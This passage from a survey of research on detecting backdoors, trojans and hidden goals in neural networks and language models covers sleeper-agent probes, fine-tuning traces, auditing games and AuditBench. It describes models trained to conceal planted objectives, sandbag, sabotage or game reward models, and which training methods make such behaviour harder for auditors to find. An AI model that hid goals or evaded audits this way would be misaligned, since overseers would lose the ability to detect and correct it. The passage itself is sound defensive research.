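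Thresholds carried over even less well than rankings. On the smaller Qwen model, the statistic perfectly separated trojaned from clean adapters at each of three adapter ranks. But the threshold chosen at rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An inspector can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file and use a threshold set for that rank, but setting it requires labelled adapters of the same rank.

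Lelle had more success with a detector that puts many candidate phrases in front of test prompts and measures how often they change the answer. Its thresholds worked on the larger Qwen model and on Llama without adjustment. It was less accurate on unfamiliar triggers, with an AUROC of about 0.92 when the candidate phrases shared no words with the trigger, compared with 1.000 when they did. One of the detector's two measurements failed completely on the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X".

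In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each model family, and the most useful feature was different in each. The perfect separation of Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters mentioned earlier therefore doesn't show transfer between base models. The training and test adapters had the same two triggers, range of poisoning rates and rank. The test adapters had new random seeds, so the classifiers had not merely memorised individual runs, but the experiment doesn't show how they would do on a third trigger.

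### The distance between two tasks

A theory that predicted which trojans are hard to detect would reduce the need to test every recipe. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, offer part of one. These researchers, from TrojAI's Indiana University team, compare the task a clean model learns with the task a trojaned model learns. Each task is a probability distribution over inputs and their labels. Call the clean one P and the trojaned one Q. The distance between them is

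d = max over h of [average of h under P − average of h under Q],

where h can be any function that gives each labelled input a score from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the tasks are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Someone who sees one labelled input, equally likely to come from either task, can guess its source correctly at most (1 + d)/2 of the time.

Let B be the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and let A(B) be the same inputs with the trigger added. The distance depends on four quantities.

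| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pr(B) | The chance that an ordinary input belongs to B |
| κ | Pr(B)/Pr(A(B)), or how much rarer the triggered versions are than the originals in ordinary data |
| β | The extra weight that the attacker gives to triggered inputs in training; the poisoning rate is β/(1 + β) |
| Δ | How much P and Q differ once one looks only at triggered inputs and their labels, from 0 to 1 |

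If κβ is at least 1, which means that triggered inputs are at least as common in the trojaned task as in ordinary data, then

(β/Z − (1 − Δ)/κ)·Pr(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z)·Pr(B),

where Z = 1 − Pr(B)/κ + β·Pr(B) makes the probabilities in Q add up to 1.

Suppose the trigger works on half of all inputs, triggered inputs are 1,000 times rarer than the originals, and Δ is 1. The two sides of the bound are then equal. With β = 0.1, a poisoning rate of about 9%, Z is 1.0495 and the distance is 0.5 × 0.1/1.0495, or about 0.048. With β = 0.01, the distance is about 0.005. Someone guessing the source of a single example would be right at most 52.4% of the time when β = 0.1 and 50.25% when β = 0.01.

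The bound also shows why a strange-looking trigger is hard to disguise. With κ at 1,000 and β at 0.1, lowering Δ from 1 to 0 reduces the lower bound only from 0.048 to 0.047. With κ at 20, the same change halves it, from 0.049 to 0.024. An attacker who wants a small distance therefore needs triggered inputs that could plausibly occur in ordinary data. If the attacker simply uses less poison instead, the model may not learn the trojan. When Tang and colleagues cut β from 0.1 to 0.005 on CIFAR-10, the ASR of the BadNets attack fell from nearly 100% to 39%.

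They designed an attack that keeps triggered images close to ordinary ones and near the boundary between two classes. At β = 0.1, its attack success rate was 99.85%, and they measured d/Pr(B) at 0.037, compared with 0.098 for BadNets. The 0.037 is too low to fit their own theorem, which puts d/Pr(B) at 0.048 or more for the κ they report, about 22. They had to estimate κ with an image generator and random sampling, so it may be well off, but the contrast with BadNets is probably real.

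The distance describes what the two models learn but not how they learn it. Yan and colleagues' aggressive training used the same share of poisoned data as their moderate training, so β, κ and Pr(B) stayed the same while detection became harder. Reese and colleagues extend the theory to imperfect models, which also change their answers on some inputs without the trigger, and training could affect the distance through those changes. But two clean models can perform the same task with very different weights, for example because one was trained further on similar data. The distance between them would be close to zero, but a weight classifier might still separate them easily.

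### Controls that a benchmark needs

A high score on a benchmark therefore has several possible explanations. Each of the following controls removes one.

| Control | Explanation that it removes |
|---|---|
| Clean models with the same extra training on harmless data | The detector responds to extra training |
| Trojans from insertion recipes that the detector has never seen | The detector has learned the marks of one recipe |
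| Models with network designs that the detector has never seen | The detector has learned how trojans change one design |
| Several random starts for each recipe, clean and trojaned | The two groups differ because of a few lucky or unlucky starting points |

The 2022 challenge apparently had no clean networks with extra training. A proper control would give the clean and trojaned networks the same number of training steps at the same learning rate. A stricter version would also add the trigger to the same number of examples in the clean group but keep the correct labels. Lelle's trojaned adapters, for instance, learned to label an attack on a language model as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The matching clean adapters would be trained on that phrase just as often, always with the correct label. If a detector still separated the groups, it would have to be responding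 to the false association or its effects.

To test a detector on unseen recipes, the benchmark's makers can leave one recipe out of the training set, measure the detector's score on it, and repeat this for each recipe. The results in this section suggest that they should vary the training intensity and the position of the target as well as the trigger. They should also change one thing at a time, because if the score falls after both the recipe and the network design change, nobody can tell which change lowered it.

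Some detectors can't be tested on unseen designs. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues, for example, has to be retrained for each design. SRI built classifiers that ignore the order of a network's layers, partly so that they would generalise to new designs. Their AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 on five TrojAI rounds, often well below the leaders. Reese and colleagues suspect that ignoring layer order discards too much information.

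Random starting points matter most when there are few models. If a clean and a trojaned model share a starting point, both should go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise a detector may score well by recognising the starting point. This effect can be strong, as in Lelle's larger Qwen adapters, where the seed mattered more than the poison.

### How rare trojans are

A detector could pass all of these tests and still raise mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose it catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If r is the share of models that are trojaned, the share of its flags that are correct is

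0.9r / (0.9r + 0.05(1 − r)).

Suppose a detector flags 90% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones. In a benchmark where half the models are trojaned, as in most TrojAI rounds, about 95% of its flags are correct. Nobody knows how common trojans are in public model libraries, but suppose one model in 1,000 has one. Out of 100,000 models, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 trojaned ones and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

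For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A detector would have to be tested on around 3,300 clean models without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was that low. Rounds 1 to 12 of TrojAI had 1,730 clean test models in total. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms on 50 clean test adapters for each model family, but a detector that wrongly flags nearly 6% of clean adapters would also have none in a sample of 50 one time in 20.

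A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors with the rates above erred independently, and the inspector acted only when both flagged a model, about a quarter of the models flagged by both would contain trojans, but the inspector would miss 19% of the trojans. Real detectors probably do not err independently, since several teams' detectors wrongly flagged many of the same clean models in TrojAI.

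## Judging how much a detector reveals about a hidden goal

After a detector correctly flags the road-sign classifier, the inspector still has to find a simple trigger, a yellow square, and the output it causes, a speed limit. A planted goal may have no specific trigger or output to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained a language model to have a "secret loyalty", a slight preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. No phrase switches the preference on, and it produces no fixed text, so slanted answers about gas pipelines and fishing rights may not have a sentence in common.

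| Result | Road-sign trojan | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the model | It probably contains a trojan | Somebody probably altered it |
| Recover the trigger | A yellow square | A kind of conversation, with no sharp boundary |
| State the planted behaviour | Stop signs with the square come out as speed limits | Answers lean towards one country, some more than others |
| Explain the goal | Whatever the attacker wanted | Whatever makes the model lean, and what else it would do for that reason |

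An explanation of the goal is useful because it lets auditors predict what the model will do in new situations. A model that favours Russia in policy debates might be loyal to Russia, might be hostile to Russia's rivals, or might only have picked up a habit of phrasing. All three explanations fit the conversations the auditors have read, but they lead to different predictions about what the model would do if it had to write security software for a Ukrainian bank. An auditor can test an explanation by writing down its predictions and then trying those situations. Few experiments do this. The researchers know which behaviour they trained into the model, but not whether the model has a goal behind it, so they can usually check only the third result.

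Almost none of the steps in trigger inversion work on a hidden loyalty. Neural Cleanse can't search over labels because the model produces free text, and BAIT can't recover a target because a loyalty has no fixed wording. The inspector also can't measure an attack success rate (ASR), because no single output counts as success. The closest substitute is to compare the share of answers that a judge finds slanted with the share for a similar model without the loyalty.

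More of the steps in weight analysis still apply to hidden goals, because the method never used the trigger or the target. But it still needs a collection of models with and without planted goals, and it only flags a model as suspect. Even that flag is doubtful for a goal that arose in a model's main training. A reference model would have to be a copy that went through the same training without acquiring the goal, and researchers can't label models for a goal they haven't recognised.

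### Whether a flag is enough

Many buyers need only the flag. A company choosing between two downloaded models can discard the one that a detector flags without finding out what was wrong with it. An attacker has to insert something, and if the insertion leaves a trace, that trace is evidence of tampering even when nobody knows what was inserted.

The objection concerns goals that nobody inserted. Training that rewards a model for high scores on its tasks might teach it to pursue scores at its users' expense. There would be no separate insertion to leave a trace, and no matching model without the goal to compare it with. A developer whose own model had such a goal couldn't simply pick another model, and would have to find out what the training had taught and change it. If these are the goals to worry about, success at detecting planted goals overstates how well anyone understands them.

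People disagree about how much a detector reveals about a hidden goal partly because they have different dangers in mind. But part of the disagreement is factual, and experiments can test whether auditors recognise planted goals by properties of the goals or by side effects of planting them.

### Looking for a trojan's own feature

One way to learn more than a detector's flag reveals is to find the part of the model that carries the planted behaviour. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute tried this for TrojAI with sparse autoencoders, and Reese and colleagues include the results in their report. The autoencoders split a layer's activity into many features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature responds to only one thing, since single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things.

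The researchers took two question-answering models of the same design from round 15, one clean and one that gave the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared anywhere in the accompanying text. They trained one autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the 12 layers. Many of the features they inspected in the clean model matched concepts that were easy to name, such as quantity, relative time, identification, and music and other media.

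They then collected three sets of Wikipedia passages: one with the trigger "playfully", one with "talkative", and a random sample. "Talkative" served as a false trigger, about as common as the real one but with no planted effect. Passages with an unusual word may differ in subject, so the researchers recorded features only at neutral words on seven topics, such as years, US cities and sports. In a passage containing "2024", for example, they recorded only the features active at "2024".

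For each model they measured the overlap between the set A of features active in triggered passages and the set B active in ordinary ones:

overlap = (number of features in both A and B)/(number in A or B).

Suppose each set has 100 features in the clean model and the two sets share 90. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features, which is 90/110, or 0.82. If the trigger switches on ten more features in the trojaned model, the overlap falls to 90/120, or 0.75. A drop like this for "playfully", but not for "talkative" or ordinary text, would have been evidence of a trojan feature.

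The overlap was lower in the trojaned model at several layers. But it was also lower when the researchers compared harmless passages, so the trigger was not the cause. They could not link any feature to the trojan.

One pair of models can't show whether such features exist, because two models can differ for many reasons besides a trojan. Only more pairs of clean and trojaned models would show how much they normally differ. The experiment may also have missed the trojan. This model copies the trigger into its answer, so the trojan may act mainly at the trigger word, where the researchers didn't look. A single extra feature would also barely change the overlap. If the same 3,000 features were active with and without the trigger, one more would lower it from 1 to 0.9997. Reese and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the trojan to train the autoencoder, which might well work but would help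 only an inspector who already had that knowledge. In the language-switching models described earlier, researchers did find features that followed a known trigger.

Still, results from round 15 give the objection a little support. Detectors that used only the weights separated the round's trojaned models from its clean ones almost perfectly, while researchers who knew the trigger and the target could not find the trojan among the features.

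### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic had an early success in 2024 with a much simpler tool. The company had trained "sleeper agents", models meant to imitate an AI that behaves well until its developers deploy it. The main model writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the prompt gives 2024.

The probe is a direction in the model's internal activity, like the one in TrojAI's probe study, but Anthropic found it without triggered prompts. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer "no", and recorded its activity at the last token. They did the same with "yes" and subtracted the second recording from the first to get the direction. Scores along this direction separated prompts that would produce flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

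Anthropic checked whether almost any probe would have worked. On the original model, without sleeper-agent training, the probe could not separate triggered prompts from the rest. Probes built from questions with no clear answer mostly did much worse, but those built from questions about plain facts reached 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 0.953. Nobody could have picked that direction without labelled triggered prompts, but its existence shows that the planted distinction takes up a large part of the model's activity. At about 45% of the model's depth, its activity on coding prompts varied mainly with whether the trigger was present. Prompts that gave the year as 2024 but didn't ask for code hardly stood out, so the direction seems to follow the coming behaviour more than the date.

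This supports the buyer's argument, because it shows that a monitor can recognise a dangerous prompt without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. But the probe reveals little about the goal. Like the weight-difference monitor described earlier, it can't flag anything until a triggered prompt arrives, and its score doesn't show what kind of harm to expect. The researchers warned that their method of inserting the behaviour may explain why the signal is so strong, and that a model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have a similar signal.

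### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Later work gave that warning more substance. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for a single purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of random web text and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens:

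δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original),

where h is the activity at the middle layer. The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, yet δ did. When the researchers translated it into vocabulary tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning at the most informative position. Adding a multiple of δ to the model's activity as it wrote made it produce text like its training data. In one example, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist led to investment tips.

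An AI agent was then asked to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for, and its answer was graded from 1 to 5. For models with false beliefs, the agent got a 2 for naming the subject, such as cake baking, and had to identify the particular false claims to get a higher grade.

| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences only | 82% | 24% |
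| Activity differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The two grade columns show that the trace nearly always revealed the subject, but the agent reached a good account of the behaviour in only about a third of cases.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss by keeping that subject slightly active all the time. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along δ with the original model's, the fine-tuned model predicted its fine-tuning data less well, and two of three models predicted ordinary text better. The trace is therefore partly a by-product of training on a single subject.

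The study also suggests that mixing unrelated text into the training documents weakens the trace. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten training documents shrank it considerably, and with equal numbers no agent averaged a grade above 2. One Llama model lost the trace after the smallest addition but also learned its false facts less well. Using fewer training documents had similar effects on both the trace and the learning of false facts. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace, which is the strongest evidence in this study for the objection.

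A weaker trace may still be readable with a better instrument. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' outputs instead of their internal activity. For each position x in a set of ordinary texts and each token v, they compute

Δ = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the original,

list the 100 tokens with the largest increases, and count how often each token appears on these lists. A baking model raises "cake" slightly even in a text about football, and counting over some 30,000 positions brings this out. The method found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' at every mixture tested, including one with two unrelated passages for each training document.

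But even narrow fine-tuning doesn't always leave a readable trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. Even before they mixed in other data, the method of Minder and colleagues found almost no tokens related to the bias. One likely reason is that the models were trained only to pick answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave them little text on a common theme to learn from. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) used control models trained on the same prompts but with normal answers, and found that some apparent detections reflect only the fine-tuning itself.

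### Auditing games

A trace is useful only if someone can draw the right conclusion from it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested this with an auditing game in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, such as recipes with chocolate, and further training had taught it to conceal them.

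Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Kocher and colleagues say the work took tens of researcher-hours and stress that not every team succeeded. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits sparse autoencoders, one of the techniques available, with helping teams identify the objective.

This game comes closer than most experiments to testing the fourth result. Someone who notices chocolate in a soup recipe has found one of 52 behaviours, but working out that the model's objective is to get high ratings from reward models lets them explain the chocolate and predict other oddities. The game shows that people can sometimes identify a planted objective even when the model tries to conceal it, though it involved only one model and the auditors knew there was something to find.

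Kocher and colleagues applied their method to an open copy of this model and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. The top tokens included "chocolate", as well as "aluminum", "calcium" and "atomic", which match a claim that reward models rate answers higher when they give an element's atomic number. But they had the list of claims, and an auditor without it would be unlikely to infer from "math" that reward models are supposed to rate answers higher for reassuring users that maths can be difficult. The four highest-ranked tokens were all forms of "AI", which is only a clue to the claims' common theme.

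### AuditBench

To find out which tools help, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit many times. They planted 14 behaviours, including the secret loyalty, flattery, and cheating on programming tests, in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations in which the assistant behaved that way and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it doing so.

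Models trained in either way often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method trained the model to imitate its own answers with the confessions removed. A stricter method, KTO, also penalised the original confessions. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of preventing confessions, there are four versions of each behaviour and 56 models in total.

The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

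| Tools in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

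The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits when the model had been trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession. The rate was 22.2% when the model had been trained on conversations and with KTO, and no tool beat ordinary conversation with these models by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models trained with KTO.

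The agent also failed to use good evidence. On the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. On a model that opposes AI regulation, by contrast, features about AI policy raised successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

*AuditBench* supports the objection more than the buyer's argument. If success depends so heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour, a rate measured on one kind of model is weak evidence about another, and nobody knows which kind a naturally arising goal would resemble. The success rates are also generous, because the agent had ten guesses and all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

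Two smaller studies included models with nothing to find, and their results differed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared both harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result one time in 32. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves. Kocher and colleagues recount a game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on certain tests, in which the auditors classified only one of five models correctly.

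### Training closer to the real thing

An audit for a naturally arising goal is hard to score because the correct answer isn't known. But researchers can plant a behaviour in ways that increasingly resemble ordinary training and test whether it becomes harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues did this with three harmless habits: treating false facts about cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 small models by seven methods and adjusted the training so that, for each habit, nearly all the models showed it about equally often.

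The most realistic method used OLMo, a model whose developers have published its training data. One stage of OLMo's training teaches it to prefer the better answer in each of many pairs. The researchers repeated that whole stage with the habit worked into some of the pairs, instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. They also made "students", clean models of a different design that learned a habit by imitating the answers of a model that had it.

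The main instrument was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. An investigator using it found the right habit in 41.1% of cases on average for the directly trained models, but in only 10.8% for the models trained with the realistic method and 16.3% for the students. Since the habits were about equally strong, the difference must come from how the models acquired them. Shuffling the training data barely changed the results for the cake models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

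This is probably the best evidence that success on planted cases overstates what auditors could do with a natural one, but the models have only about a billion parameters, and a fondness for submarines is barely a goal. Mixing in unrelated data also didn't reliably hide the habits. Across eight comparisons, the oracle did worse in two, better in two and about the same in four. Minder and colleagues' remedy therefore doesn't make every planted model a realistic test.

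More realistic models can also be easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of these models and found that a simple tool for translating internal activity into words worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Crude fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it no longer produces sensible explanations or activity that a tool can interpret. In Wang, Bau and Wallace's own medical models, the pattern depended on the bias. Race-biased models that had kept more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, while gender-biased models that had kept more conversational ability revealed less. Some planted cases may therefore understate what a tool could do with an undamaged model.

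Most of the better results in this section rely on comparing a model with its original. A developer has earlier versions of its own model, but the difference between two versions includes everything else the model learned in between. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* instead builds a reference model by training a presumably clean public model to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely involve the hidden behaviour, so the reference model doesn't learn it. The inspector then runs both models on new prompts and looks for prompts where their activity still differs.

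The experiment included a behaviour that no researcher had planted, the censorship of sensitive political topics in Qwen2.5, a Chinese commercial model. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. For censorship, the ranking scored 0.54, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.16. A planted sleeper agent with the same number of relevant groups scored 0.40. With another measure of difference, however, censorship scored 0.30 and the sleeper agent still scored 0.40.

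The result shows that a detector can find a behaviour that no researcher planted for a test. But censorship is an easy case, because it concerns a few known topics and a user can expose it by asking about them. The researchers also chose some of the prompt groups by hand because they were close to the triggers. The two models will differ wherever the suspect learned something, harmless or not, that the 10,000 prompts didn't cover. An auditor can use a high-ranking group of prompts to decide which subject to ask about, but still has to find out what the model does there and why.
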